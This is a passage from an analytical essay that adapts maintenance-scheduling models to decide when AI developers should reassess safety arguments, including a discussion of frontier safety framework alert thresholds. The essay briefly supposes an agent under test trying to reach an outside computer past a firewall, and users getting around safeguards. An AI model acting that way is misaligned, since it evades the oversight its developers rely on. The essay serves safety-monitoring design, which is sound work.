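The cards contained no costs, so hospital staff estimated them: £15 for an inspection, £2,000 for a volumetric pump breakdown and £1,000 for a peristaltic pump breakdown. With these figures, Wang's chapter recommends inspecting the volumetric pumps about every 30 days and the peristaltic pumps about every 70. The hospital was inspecting both every six months. If the fitted delay is right, about 22 percent of transducer defects would end in a breakdown with monthly inspections, compared with 80 percent in the records.

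There are two reasons for caution about the 30-day figure. Wang warns that it is sensitive to the cost of a breakdown, which staff found extremely hard to estimate because a pump might fail while a patient depended on it. The thesis also reports that the fitted model predicted the battery breakdowns well but was very poor for the transducers, with a chi-squared statistic of 72.5 where a good fit would give about 8. Wang suspected the data, since the manufacturer had replaced many transducers before they failed and some of those may already have been faulty. The case for inspecting more often than every six months looks strong for both pumps, but the exact figure for the volumetric pumps comes from a model that failed its goodness-of-fit test. Baker and Wang's published version, *Estimating the delay-time distribution of faults in repairable machinery from failure data*, gives the reliability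 of the pump components under different inspection intervals with 95 percent confidence limits, which is more useful to a planner than a single best interval.

### What would the delay time of an AI system be?

For an AI system, the delay time would start when an assessment could first show that a claim in the safety argument was false, and end with the first resulting harm. In the earlier scaffolding example, it runs from the day the scaffolding works to the day someone does harm with it. For an agent that acts by itself, the start could be the first near miss. Suppose an agent under test tries to reach an outside computer on 3 March and a firewall stops it, but a similar attempt succeeds on 20 June. The delay time is then 109 days, and anyone reviewing the logs monthly would have had at least three chances to find the problem.

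As with the rusting bracket, the delay depends on the inspection. An assessment that covers the model's capabilities but not the logs would not find the near miss, so it may give no warning. A different test might have exposed the same tendency before March, in which case the true delay is longer than 109 days. The end point is also a choice, as it is with the crack. A successful connection, a login to someone else's system and a copied patient record would each give a different delay time, so a developer has to pick one definition before collecting any data.

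The incidents of 2026 supply almost none of this. The dates from OpenAI and Anthropic in the last section give only the undetected time, from the harmful act to its discovery, which begins when the delay time ends. To get a delay time, a developer would have to search older logs for the first near miss with the same cause. Investigators with complete logs could answer this, Christer and Waller's first question, better than a technician working from memory. They would still have to guess the answer to the second, how much longer the harm would have taken to occur. A developer who fixes a defect before it causes harm learns only that the delay time was longer than the time already elapsed.

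Those incidents also violate the assumption that a failure is obvious at once, so a warning period may end in a hidden failure. *Optimal Test Interval for a Monotone Safety System* (Aven, 2009) models standby safety equipment with this problem. Each component can be sound, partly defective or failed, and only a test reveals which. The owner pays for each test, each overhaul and the time the system spends failed, and overhauls the system as soon as a test shows that one more step of deterioration would disable it. This model fits an AI developer's position better than the basic delay-time model does, but it requires two sets of rates, and the developer may not know even one of them.

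Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer had measured four delay times and that they averaged six months. If delays are exponential, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from 2.7 to 22 months. With the other invented figures unchanged, the best time between assessments would then be between 2.1 and 4.9 months, and assessing every 2.8 months would cost at most about 16 percent more than the best schedule anywhere in that range. Four records would therefore be enough to choose a fairly good schedule, provided that the delays are exponential and all four come from the same process. The second condition is harder to meet, because an AI developer may change the model and its safeguards between incidents, whereas Wang had 100 defects in one component of 105 similar pumps.

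Four records would also be weak evidence of how many defects give no warning. Even if a near miss had preceded all four, up to 53 percent of all defects could still lack one, at the same level of confidence.

### Harm without warning

Defects that cause failure without warning can be common even in heavy machinery. Wang's chapter describes an extrusion press at an English copper works that handled 70 percent of the works' products. Staff inspected it for about two hours every week, and the company found that the share of time lost to stoppages had fallen from 7.8 to 5.8 percent. Yet in the best-fitting model, 55 percent of defects caused a failure the moment they arose, with a standard error of about 24 percentage points. The rate at which defects arose was much easier to estimate than the delay before they caused a failure. The rate was known to within about 8 percent, but the standard error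 of the delay parameter for the remaining defects was larger than the estimate itself.

If a share p of defects gives no warning, the share causing harm rises from b(T) to p + (1 − p)b(T), and no schedule can bring it below p. With the press's 55 percent as p, the lowest yearly cost in the invented AI example rises from $3.7 million to $7.9 million, of which $5.5 million is harm that assessments cannot prevent. The best interval lengthens from 2.8 to 4.6 months because assessments could prevent a smaller share of the harms. On these figures, a developer alarmed by a run of sudden incidents would do more good by spending money on preventing defects or limiting their damage than on more frequent assessments.

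Short warnings have a similar effect. If delays are exponentially distributed, assessments save money only when the mean delay is longer than c/(αH), which is about 15 days in the invented example. With a mean delay of one month, the best interval is 49 days, which reduces the yearly cost only from $10 million with no assessments to $8.0 million. When the mean delay is about 15 days or less, catching the warnings would require continuous monitoring, and even that may not work.

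When there is no warning period, b(T) equals 1 for every interval, so under the formula it is best never to assess. This holds only if the harm is a single event that everyone notices and that ends with the repair. If the first harm leaves the claim broken and losses continue unnoticed, as they could have after the Medicare breach, an assessment can still end them sooner, and the hidden-failure formula applies.

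## When does acting on measured condition beat acting on the calendar?

The schedules discussed so far all fix inspection dates in advance. Maintenance staff had a strong reason to act on measured condition instead, because most parts in airline records had no age at which they wore out.

### Why age is a poor guide

United Airlines plotted the chance of failure against age for many kinds of aircraft part, and Nowlan and Heap published the curves in 1978. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, a trade-press summary, gives the share of items that followed each curve. Only 4 percent followed the "bathtub" curve, in which failures are common at first, then rare, then common again as the item wears out. Another 2 percent wore out at a recognisable age without the early failures, and in a further 5 percent the risk rose steadily. The failure rate therefore rose with age in 11 percent of the items,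 and the other 89 percent had no wear-out zone.

For those 89 percent, an age limit achieves nothing. Let a planned replacement cost c_p and a failure c_f, and let R(T) be the chance that a part survives to age T. If staff replace the part at age T or when it fails, whichever comes first, the long-run cost per unit of time is the expected cost of one cycle divided by its expected length. A cycle here runs from one replacement to the next. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) gives the formula:

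C(T) = [c_p R(T) + c_f(1 − R(T))] / ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt.

With a constant hazard rate λ, R(T) is e^(−λT) and the formula simplifies to

C(T) = λc_f + λc_p/(e^(λT) − 1).

The first term, the cost of failures, is the same for every T. The second, the cost of discarding working parts, shrinks as T grows, so the cheapest policy is to wait for the failure. If new or newly overhauled parts fail more often than old ones, an age limit causes more failures. Nowlan and Heap found that scheduled overhauls of complex equipment often raised the failure rate for this reason.

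Even where the risk of failure rises with age, an age limit for overhaul may not save money. Nowlan and Heap examined a jet engine whose failure rate climbed slowly with age. Per million flying hours, a limit of 2,000 hours would have cut failures from 552 to 416 but sent 302 working engines to the workshop. This would have saved money only if overhauling a working engine cost less than 45 percent as much as repairing a failed one.

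The exact percentages come from one airline, United. According to Reliable, NASA compared United's figures with later Swedish and US Navy studies and found that between 8 and 23 percent of failures were related to age. Analysts may also have missed some ageing. In a study of submarine parts published by Reliabilityweb, they counted a part as ageing only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year. A part just below that threshold could go from a 10 percent yearly failure rate to about 20 percent in 33 years without being counted. Another Reliabilityweb article points out that unrecorded repairs can make an ageing part look as if it fails at random. These caveats fall far short of supporting the old belief that most equipment has a natural overhaul age.

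The airline curves are evidence against replacing equipment by age. Inspecting by date can still be useful, because an inspection finds failures that have already happened, and equipment can fail at any age. The 3.4-month interval in the running example, whose figures are invented, was calculated from a constant hazard rate, so it doesn't depend on failure becoming more likely with age.

### How a control limit works

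Nowlan and Heap preferred to inspect a part and leave it in service until it showed signs of failing. On one jet engine, mechanics turned the fan slowly and listened for broken bolts rattling inside. An engine could keep flying with up to three broken bolts, but once it reached the control limit of four, it needed an internal inspection within 75 hours.

To choose such a limit, engineers need a model of how the signal grows. A common choice for wear, corrosion and cracks is the gamma process, which is random, starts at zero and only rises. Growth in separate periods is independent, and growth over a time t follows a gamma distribution with shape a·t and scale b, so its mean is a·b·t and its variance is a·b²·t. For a given b, the parameter a sets how fast damage builds up, while b sets how uneven the growth is.

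The policy itself is simple:

1. Read the signal at fixed intervals.
2. If the reading is below the control limit M, do nothing.
3. If it is above M but below the failure level W, replace the part at the planned cost c_p.
4. If it is above W, the part has already failed, so replace it at the higher cost c_f.

The long-run cost is again the expected cost per cycle divided by the expected cycle length. If N is the mean number of readings in a cycle, t the time between readings, c_r the cost of one reading and p the chance that failure comes before the planned replacement, then

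C(M) = [c_r N + c_p + (c_f − c_p)p] / (Nt).

In an invented example, a part fails at 10 mm of wear. Each monthly measurement costs $10, a planned replacement costs $1,000 and a failure costs $5,000. With a and b both equal to 1, monthly wear growth is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 mm. It takes M + 1 readings on average to pass the limit M. The first reading above the limit exceeds it by an amount that is also exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 mm, so the chance that the part has already failed by then is e^(−(10 − M)).

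| Control limit | Parts that fail first | Mean life | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 0.2% | 5.0 months | $212 |
| 6 mm | 1.8% | 7.0 months | $163 |
| 6.7 mm | 3.7% | 7.7 months | $159 |
| 8 mm | 13.5% | 9.0 months | $181 |
| 9 mm | 36.8% | 10.0 months | $257 |

*Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components* (Song, Yousefi and colleagues, 2019) describes the same trade-off, in which a low limit wastes useful life and a high one risks a costly failure. Here the best limit is 6.7 mm, about two thirds of the way to failure.

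If the same part were replaced on the calendar, the best replacement age would be six months, at $213 a month, assuming that a failure comes to light at the end of the month under either policy. Nearly 7 percent of parts would fail before then, and the mean life would be just under six months. The control limit is 25 percent cheaper, and parts fail less often and last longer on average, because it removes fast-wearing parts early and leaves slow-wearing ones in service.

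### A comparison on real bridges

Chen and Yuan (2025), in *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration*, compared the two policies using inspection records of Ontario highway bridges. Inspectors score each bridge from 100 (best) to 0, and Chen and Yuan treated a score below 40 as failure. They set the cost of an inspection at $1, a planned replacement at $100 and a failure at $500. For each bridge they fitted two versions of the gamma process, one that keeps only the average score within the 0 to 100 scale and one that keeps every possible path within it.

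| Bridge | Version of the model | Best yearly cost by age | Best yearly cost by condition | Effect of using condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Average bounded | $2.48 | $1.91 | 23% cheaper |
| First | Every path bounded | $1.76 | $1.68 | 5% cheaper |
| Second | Average bounded | $5.76 | $4.47 | 22% cheaper |
| Second | Every path bounded | $5.43 | $4.46 | 18% cheaper |
| Third | Average bounded | $4.32 | $4.79 | 11% dearer |
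| Third | Every path bounded | $5.01 | $4.33 | 14% cheaper |

The first bridge shows how much the answer depends on the model. From the same eight inspections, one version of the model predicts a mean remaining life of 35 years and the other predicts 60. The second version also has less random variation, and if all bridges decay alike, their age predicts most of what an inspection would find.

The condition-based policy did worse than the calendar policy only for the third bridge, and that result is hard to believe. A condition-based policy can always match the calendar's schedule by inspecting the bridge once, at the planned replacement age, and replacing it whatever the result. The inspection would add about 4 cents a year to the calendar policy's $4.32, so the best condition-based policy cannot cost more than roughly $4.36 a year. The reported $4.79 probably comes from the numerical search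 rather than from any weakness of inspection.

Chen and Yuan also varied the cost of failure for the first bridge. When a failure cost twice as much as a planned replacement, acting on condition saved 16 percent under the first version of the model and 2 percent under the second. When a failure cost ten times as much, the savings were 26 and 6 percent. Acting on condition saves more when failures are costly, but the saving can still be small if the decay is regular.

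### What the signal has to provide

de Jonge, Teunter and Tinga (2017), in *The influence of practical factors on the benefits of condition-based maintenance*, list five things that decide the advantage over fixed dates: how the deterioration behaves, how severe failures are, how long it takes to set up the maintenance, how accurate the measurements are, and how much the failure level varies. For a planner, this comes down to a signal that appears before the failure, follows it closely, costs little to read and leaves time to act. The invented part shows what happens when each is missing.

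Suppose first that the part also has a 5 percent chance of snapping in any month, regardless of its wear, so some failures give no signal. The best control limit now costs $381 a month and the best age limit $429, so the control limit's advantage has fallen from 25 to 11 percent. If every failure were this sudden, neither wear readings nor replacement by age would help.

A signal can also appear in time but predict failure imprecisely. If half of the parts fail at 7 mm and half at 13 mm, and nobody can tell them apart, the limit has to be low enough to protect the weaker half. The best limit drops to 4.7 mm, and the monthly cost rises from $159 to $221. Calendar-based maintenance also becomes more expensive, at $274 a month, because the parts' lives are less predictable. In the extreme case, where the failure level is exponentially distributed, no limit helps because a worn part is no closer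 to failing than a fresh one.

With monthly readings, replacing at the control limit beats replacing on fixed dates as long as each reading costs less than $64. Above that price, staff would have to measure less often or go back to fixed dates.

If a planned replacement takes a month to arrange and staff keep the limit at 6.7 mm, 16 percent of parts fail before they are replaced, instead of 3.7 percent, and the cost rises to $199 a month. Lowering the limit to about 5.2 mm brings the cost back down to $176. The limit has to be lower for longer delays, until staff must order a replacement at the first reading of a new part, which means they are replacing parts on a calendar schedule while also paying for measurements.

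### False alarms against late alarms

Wear only increases, so one high reading is enough to act on. Many signals, however, fluctuate even when nothing is wrong, as would the weekly count of flagged conversations, the hypothetical trigger for reassessing an AI system mentioned earlier. A low limit on that count would trigger needless assessments, and a high one would let a real change go unnoticed for longer.

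A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, eases this trade-off by adding up evidence over several readings. In a simple version, the developer calls a week "high" if the count is above a level that it exceeds in only one week in five when nothing is wrong. Each high week adds one point to a running score, and any other week subtracts one, but the score never goes below zero. When the score reaches a chosen limit, the developer holds an assessment and resets it to zero. With a limit of 3, for example, the sequence high, normal, high, high, high gives scores of 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which triggers an assessment in the fifth week.

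If each week is high with probability p, the score takes 1/p weeks on average to climb from 0 to 1. Each further point takes an average of 1/p weeks plus (1 − p)/p times the average for the previous point, because the score may fall back first. When p is 0.2, the first four points take 5, 25, 105 and 425 weeks. If a break in the safety argument makes three weeks in five high, p is 0.6 and the same points take 1.7, 2.8, 3.5 and 4.0 weeks.

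The table combines these times with the running example's invented figures. Costs are in millions of dollars a year. The total includes $0.20 million for the assessments that real breaks trigger.

| Alarm at a score of | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a break | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 4.16 | 0.32 | 4.68 |
| 2 | 30 | 4.4 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.75 |
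| 3 | 135 | 8.0 | 0.15 | 1.53 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 560 | 12.0 | 0.04 | 2.30 | 2.54 |

Raising the alarm level by one point makes false alarms at least four times rarer but delays the detection of a break by only three or four weeks, which is why adding up evidence works better than reacting to single weeks. An alarm level of 2 costs the least, at $1.75 million, compared with $2.83 million for the best fixed schedule. The best level would be higher if assessments cost more and lower if breaks did more damage.

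The comparison favors the chart, though, because it uses a strong signal. If a break made only two weeks in five high, an alarm at 2 would take nearly nine weeks to go off and the total would be $2.58 million, so little of the advantage would remain. The developer would also need to know how often high weeks occur when the safety argument is sound, because an error in that rate could be expensive. If two healthy weeks in five were high instead of one, false alarms would come every nine weeks instead of every thirty and would alone cost about $2.4 million a year.

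### Using dates and triggers together

Most condition-based policies still include a schedule, because someone has to take the readings. Nowlan and Heap describe turbine vane inspections in which the result of each inspection determined how long to wait before the next one. Mechanics inspected the vanes again after 600 hours if the burn damage was small, and after 200, 75 or 30 hours as it grew.

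Scheduled assessments also catch failures that the signal misses. Suppose that the weekly count in the running example reacts to only half of all breaks. Without scheduled assessments, the developer would find the other half only when a false alarm happened to prompt an assessment. With the same invented figures, the best mixture is an alarm at 2 and an assessment whenever about five and a half months have passed without one. It costs roughly $2.7 million a year, barely less than the calendar alone, so the signal is worth very little here. A developer who relied on the signal without any scheduled assessments would pay more.

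The right response to a warning also depends on when the next scheduled date falls. Kálosi, Kapodistria and Resing (2016) analysed this dependence in *Condition-based maintenance at both scheduled and unscheduled opportunities*. Their model follows a single component through the two stages of the delay-time model, with defects arising at rate α and turning into failures at rate μ. The owner can always see whether there is a defect, but can replace the component before it fails only at scheduled service visits or at unscheduled opportunities, when a different part of the system fails and engineers are already on site. A replacement costs c_s at a scheduled visit, more at an unscheduled one (c_u), and most after a failure (c_f).

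A component without a defect should stay in place. A defective one should go at the next scheduled visit, provided that (α + μ)c_s is less than μc_f. At an unscheduled opportunity, the owner should replace it only if the next scheduled visit is at least t* away, where

t* = 1/(α + μ) × ln{[μc_f − (α + μ)c_s] / [μc_f − (α + μ)c_u]}.

If the denominator is zero or negative, unscheduled replacement is too expensive and the owner should always wait. Only the time left until the next visit matters, because the owner is choosing between paying more now and risking a failure before the cheaper date. The formula therefore does not include the frequency of unscheduled opportunities.

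In the numerical example, α is 0.4, μ is 1, a scheduled replacement costs 4,000, an unscheduled one costs 10,000 and a failure costs 15,000, which gives a t* of 1.6. If we read the time unit as a year and the costs as dollars, the owner should leave a known defect alone whenever the next visit is less than 19 months away. Although the defect turns into a failure after one year on average, waiting makes sense here because a failure costs only 50% more than an unscheduled replacement. If a failure cost $100,000 instead, t* would shrink to 24 days.

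Kálosi and colleagues found no considerable differences in cost between their optimal policy, replacing only at scheduled visits, and replacing at every opportunity. Their table partly supports this. Using unscheduled opportunities as well as scheduled ones never saves more than about 2 percent. But an owner who takes every opportunity without considering the calendar pays up to 20 percent more than the optimum, mostly for replacements that could have waited.

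The saving is small because failures are cheap. If a failure instead costs $100,000 and the other costs stay the same, their formulas give the following yearly costs for one scheduled visit and an average of two unscheduled opportunities a year.

| Policy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Replace only after failure | $28,571 |
| Scheduled visits only | $14,057 |
| Unscheduled opportunities only | $14,118 |
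| Both | $10,559 |

Fixed dates or unscheduled triggers alone halve the cost, and using both saves a further quarter. The two complement each other because a fixed date limits how long a defect can wait, and an unscheduled trigger can shorten that wait. Their savings overlap, so a developer who already uses one won't get the full benefit of adding the other.

*Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (Drent, Kapodistria and Resing, 2019) assumes that preventive maintenance fails to fix the defect with a fixed probability. The paper mentions software updates among the minor repairs that may not restore a system to as-new condition. The best policy still has a limit that depends on the time to the next planned visit. The model also allows the owner to restart the clock after an unscheduled repair, so that the next planned visit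 comes a full interval later.

When each maintenance visit has a high fixed cost, servicing several components at once saves money. In *A condition-based maintenance policy for multi-component systems*, Zhu, Peng and van Houtum jointly choose one maintenance interval for all components and a control limit for each. Song and colleagues study sealed systems, in which staff inspect all components on the same day and replace the whole unit if any one is past its limit. The shared interval is a compromise, too short for some components and too long for others. A developer who reassesses a whole safety argument at once faces the same compromise, since some claims are likely to fail sooner than others.

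Kálosi and colleagues' result applies to AI with one change. In their model, an unscheduled opportunity is only a convenient time to act, and the failure that creates it is unrelated to the component being maintained. An incident at another AI developer can also be evidence that a developer's own safety argument no longer holds, as it was for Anthropic after the Hugging Face disclosure. When it is, the case for acting before the next scheduled date is stronger than the formula for t* implies.

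## What could signal that an AI safety argument has weakened?

From the weekly count of flagged conversations described in the last section, a developer can see that something has changed, but not what. A jump in flags might mean that users have found a way around a safeguard, or only that a popular video has led thousands of people to try to get around it. To respond sensibly, the developer has to know which claim in the safety argument is in doubt.

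### Tying measurements to claims

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and a colleague proposed the dynamic safety case, which links claims to measurements taken during use, so that a bad reading leads to a change in the argument. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai define an indicator as a metric, a threshold, and the exposure over which the metric is counted. One of their examples, for self-taxiing aircraft, allows at most one aircraft to leave the side of the runway per million taxi operations.

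UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires measurements called safety performance indicators. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim in the safety argument, and a reading past its threshold means that the claim no longer holds. The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which detect problems before a serious loss (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). An unexpected activation of a fail-safe is a leading indicator. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone.

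Suppose an AI developer claims that its system gives a useful answer to at most 1 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack. Every week, staff send the deployed system 500 newly written requests for such help and count the useful answers. The developer treats a count of 12 or more as a warning that the true rate has risen above 1 percent. If the true rate is still 1 percent, the count averages 5, and a false alarm occurs about once every three and a half years. If the true rate rises to 3 percent, the count reaches 12 in 82 percent of weeks. At 2 percent, it reaches 12 in only 30 percent of weeks, so detection takes about three weeks on average.

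The developer also decides in advance how to respond to a reading of 12 or more. On the day of the reading, it restricts cybersecurity requests to verified customers. Within two weeks, specialists reassess only this claim and the claims that depend on it. This should take less work than a full reassessment, and it avoids checking every claim at the same interval.

But if an outsider discovers a trick that the staff have never heard of, the system may keep refusing their 500 requests while it answers his. Ratiu and colleagues describe the general weakness that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the limit, and add that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator. As a partial remedy, they propose indicators for the indicators. One of these counts losses that happened without any lower-level indicator first crossing its threshold, so it can show that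 the warnings are inadequate only after a loss.

### Good readings while the argument fails

Denney and Pai point out that a system can perform well, and even better than before, after parts of its safety argument have become invalid. For example, operators relax one safeguard to save time, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. Aviation engineers call this practical drift.

One example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to estimate its position from sensor data so that it can follow the runway's centreline. If the network goes wrong, a safeguard is supposed to disengage it. In testing, the safeguard worked 24 times out of 32. With that and the other safeguards in place, the calculated chance of running off the side of a wet runway at dusk is 1.6 in 100,000 per taxi operation, which is the approved level of risk.

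Operators then try to free the runway sooner by letting the network stay engaged through larger deviations than the safety case allows. Over the next ten taxi operations, the safeguard fails four times by the original definition. Adding these results to the test record lowers the success rate from 75 percent to 71 percent (30 of 42). The chance of an overrun rises to 2.4 in 100,000, which is about one and a half times the approved level but still in the "low" category. When the operators also delay the emergency braking, the chance rises to 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved level. Even at that rate, there is a 79 percent chance of no overruns in 1,000 taxi operations, so an indicator that counted only overruns would probably show no problem.

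Staff can detect the drift in two ways. They keep counting failures against the original requirement, even after operators have relaxed it. They also divide the current risk estimate by the approved level and track this ratio over time, which can rise for months before the risk moves into a higher category.

The same could happen with an AI system. Suppose a safety argument relies on staff reviewing every serious flag within an hour. Reviewers fall behind, managers allow a day, and no incident follows. An indicator that still counts reviews taking longer than an hour would show that the claim is false, but one that counts only those taking longer than a day would not detect the problem.

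A system can still be safe when a claim in its safety argument is false. The one-hour rule may have been stricter than necessary, in which case the developer should correct the argument and leave the system as it is. Denney and Pai want their method to show which safeguards operators can legitimately relax. But someone has to recalculate the risk to find out whether a rule was too strict, and months without an incident are poor evidence when the feared event is rare.

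Small samples also make the leading indicators unreliable. Denney and Pai allow the safeguard two failures in ten taxi operations. If each operation is one test of the safeguard, as their calculation assumes, a safeguard that still works 75 percent of the time would exceed that limit in 47 percent of samples of ten. An indicator that raises false alarms this often is useful only as a reason to collect more data.

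### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

The best-known AI counterpart of a control limit is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for severe risks from its most capable models. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. For each level, it sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan.

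How large should the buffer be? It has to cover the growth in capability until the next check and then until the response is in place. If danger starts at a score D, scores grow by g points a month, checks are T months apart and a response takes r months, then the alert belongs at

A = D − g(T + r).

In a hypothetical case, danger starts at a score of 60, scores grow by 4 points a month across successive versions, the next check is three months away, and a response takes one month. The alert threshold is then 60 − 4 × (3 + 1) = 44. A version that scores just under 44 today passes. Three months later, its successor scores just under 56 and sets off the alert. The safeguards are ready one month after that, when the score is just under 60.

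If growth doubles to 8 points a month, the alert falls to 60 − 8 × 4 = 28. If the developer left it at 44, a score just under the alert at one check could pass the danger level about two months later. The developer would find out only at the next three-month check, when the score was nearly 68, and it would reach about 76 before the response was ready. The developer could instead keep the alert at 44 and check every month. At 16 points a month, even monthly checks would fail, because the one-month response would use up the whole buffer.

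The formula assumes an exact score. If the test can be off by 5 points, the alert should be 5 points lower. Real results can be even less precise. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google said in its own summary of its frontier safety assessment that it could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Alerts do go off in practice. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary of a Google document, reports that this earlier model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

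In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18 percent. Because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, they want companies to include safety margins in their thresholds and specify their safeguards in advance.

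Google DeepMind's buffer falls short on both counts. The framework doesn't state the buffer's size in any unit, so an outsider cannot tell whether it is adequate. The company may test more often or move its alert thresholds "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate", but it has to notice the faster progress first. In the invented case, the score is already nearly 68 at the first check that could reveal the doubled growth. A single new version that gained 20 points would have the same effect without any trend to notice.

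The current version of the framework, 3.1, came out in April 2026, after that assessment, and does not settle the matter. Its sentence about the buffer is nearly the same as in version 2.0, which Google DeepMind published in February 2025. Version 3.1 does add tests for deciding whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment, and tracked capability levels, which bring in proportionate safeguards at a lower level of harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, points out that the tracked levels are not a larger buffer, because an alert threshold warns that a critical level may be near, whereas a tracked level marks a risk that already matters in itself.

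Two other provisions could make the buffer less effective. The company may wait until a model reaches the level in question before deciding on specific safeguards. If designing them takes three months instead of one, the alert in the first invented case should be set at 36 instead of 44. A response plan may also consist of updating the alert threshold, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable if the old threshold was too cautious, but outsiders would need to see the evidence to know whether it was.

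Google DeepMind would find it hard to justify a buffer of a fixed number of points while the tests keep changing, and it describes the research behind the framework as early and evolving. It could state the buffer as time instead, by committing to set each alert at least four months ahead of the critical level at the fastest growth seen so far. That commitment would still apply if the tests changed, and outsiders could check it.

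### Is it surprising, or is it worth acting?

The limit of 12 useful answers in the cyberattack example came from a statistical question: how unusual would this count be if nothing had changed? Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, separates that question from whether acting is worth its cost. He writes about forecasting models, which companies retrain on new data when the old data no longer represent the world. His rule is to retrain when

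P(shift) > (cost of retraining needlessly) / (cost of failing to retrain when needed).

If retraining costs $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day, retraining saves money if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. Katz offers reasoning and simplified examples but no experiment.

The rule also applies to extra assessments. In the running example, whose figures are invented, leaving a broken claim undetected for the 3.4 months until the next scheduled assessment would cost about $5.7 million. An extra assessment now costs $400,000, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the claim has broken exceeds 7 percent. If the scheduled assessment is a month away, the probability must exceed 24 percent. If it is less than 7.3 days away, an extra assessment costs more than it could save.

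Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before this week's reading there is a 1 percent chance the cyberattack claim no longer holds, and that if it doesn't hold, the rate of useful answers triples to 3 percent. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the claim no longer holds for each count of useful answers.

| Useful answers in 500 requests | Probability that the claim has broken | Assess with 3.4 months to go? | Assess with one month to go? |
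|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | No | No |
| 11 | 8% | Yes | No |
| 12 | 20% | Yes | No |
| 13 | 44% | Yes | Yes |

The statistical limit stays at 12, while the cost-based limit rises from 11 just after a scheduled assessment to 13 a month before the next one. The starting probability also matters, and Katz suggests raising it during turbulent periods, such as a product launch, and demanding stronger evidence in quiet ones. If the release of a new attack method raised the starting probability from 1 to 5 percent, a count of 10 would imply a 12 percent chance of a break, enough to justify an assessment with 3.4 months to go until the next scheduled one.

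The weak point of Katz's rule is that it requires an estimate of the cost of failing to act. Katz concedes that some organisations cannot make this estimate, and says that the rule then makes the disagreement explicit without resolving it. For severe harm, a cap on the probability of a break is again a better basis for the limit.

### What the retraining studies measured

Researchers have used real data to compare fixed schedules with triggers, but mostly for deciding when to retrain a model. In maintenance terms, retraining is replacement, not inspection, because it puts a different model into service. The new model may have its own faults, so retraining can create a need for reassessment instead of meeting one. The two studies below also assume that measuring a model's performance requires no resources, so they are much more useful for deciding how to respond to a measurement than for deciding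 how often to take one.

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) used two artificial datasets and five real ones to test methods for deciding when to retrain. The real datasets covered electricity prices, flight delays, suspicious reviews, game critiques and wildlife photographs. At each step, a method could keep the old model or train a new one. Its total penalty was the sum of the error rates over all steps plus a fixed penalty for each retraining. A retraining penalty of 0.9 equals the penalty for getting 90 percent of one period's predictions wrong.

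The table gives their average results for the electricity data, where the task was to predict whether the price would rise or fall.

| Method | Retrainings at price 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at price 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval, chosen from earlier data | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Alarm when the data change (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Cost-aware threshold (CARA) | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
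| Cost-aware forecast (their own method) | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The alarm checks only whether the data have changed, so it triggered the same number of retrainings at both prices. That was far too few at the low price, and at the high price it cost more than never retraining, which cost 2.78. The paper's method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and possible new ones, then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost with and without retraining. At the high price, the alarm cost 22 percent more than this method.

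The ADWIN alarm saved little compared with a fixed interval. Averaged over a range of prices, its cost was 0.4 to 6 percent lower on six of the seven datasets and 10 percent higher on flight delays. Another alarm, KSWIN, did worse than the fixed interval on five of the seven, and its average cost on the electricity data was 34 percent higher. The largest gains on the electricity data came from including the cost of acting. Regol and colleagues' method had the lowest average cost on six datasets, and CARA had the lowest, by a small margin, on flight delays.

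In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) report a bigger saving from triggers. They trained a model to predict default on 1.35 million loans and tested it year by year from 2010 to 2018. Retraining cost 5 units. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers, cost 1. Their triggered policy acted when the data had shifted far enough, and the type of action depended partly on whether performance had fallen.

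| Policy | Cost | Ranking accuracy (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Year-to-year instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.608 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 9 | 0.608 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year | 45 | 0.661 | 0.031 |
| Act on triggers | 12 | 0.641 | 0.029 |

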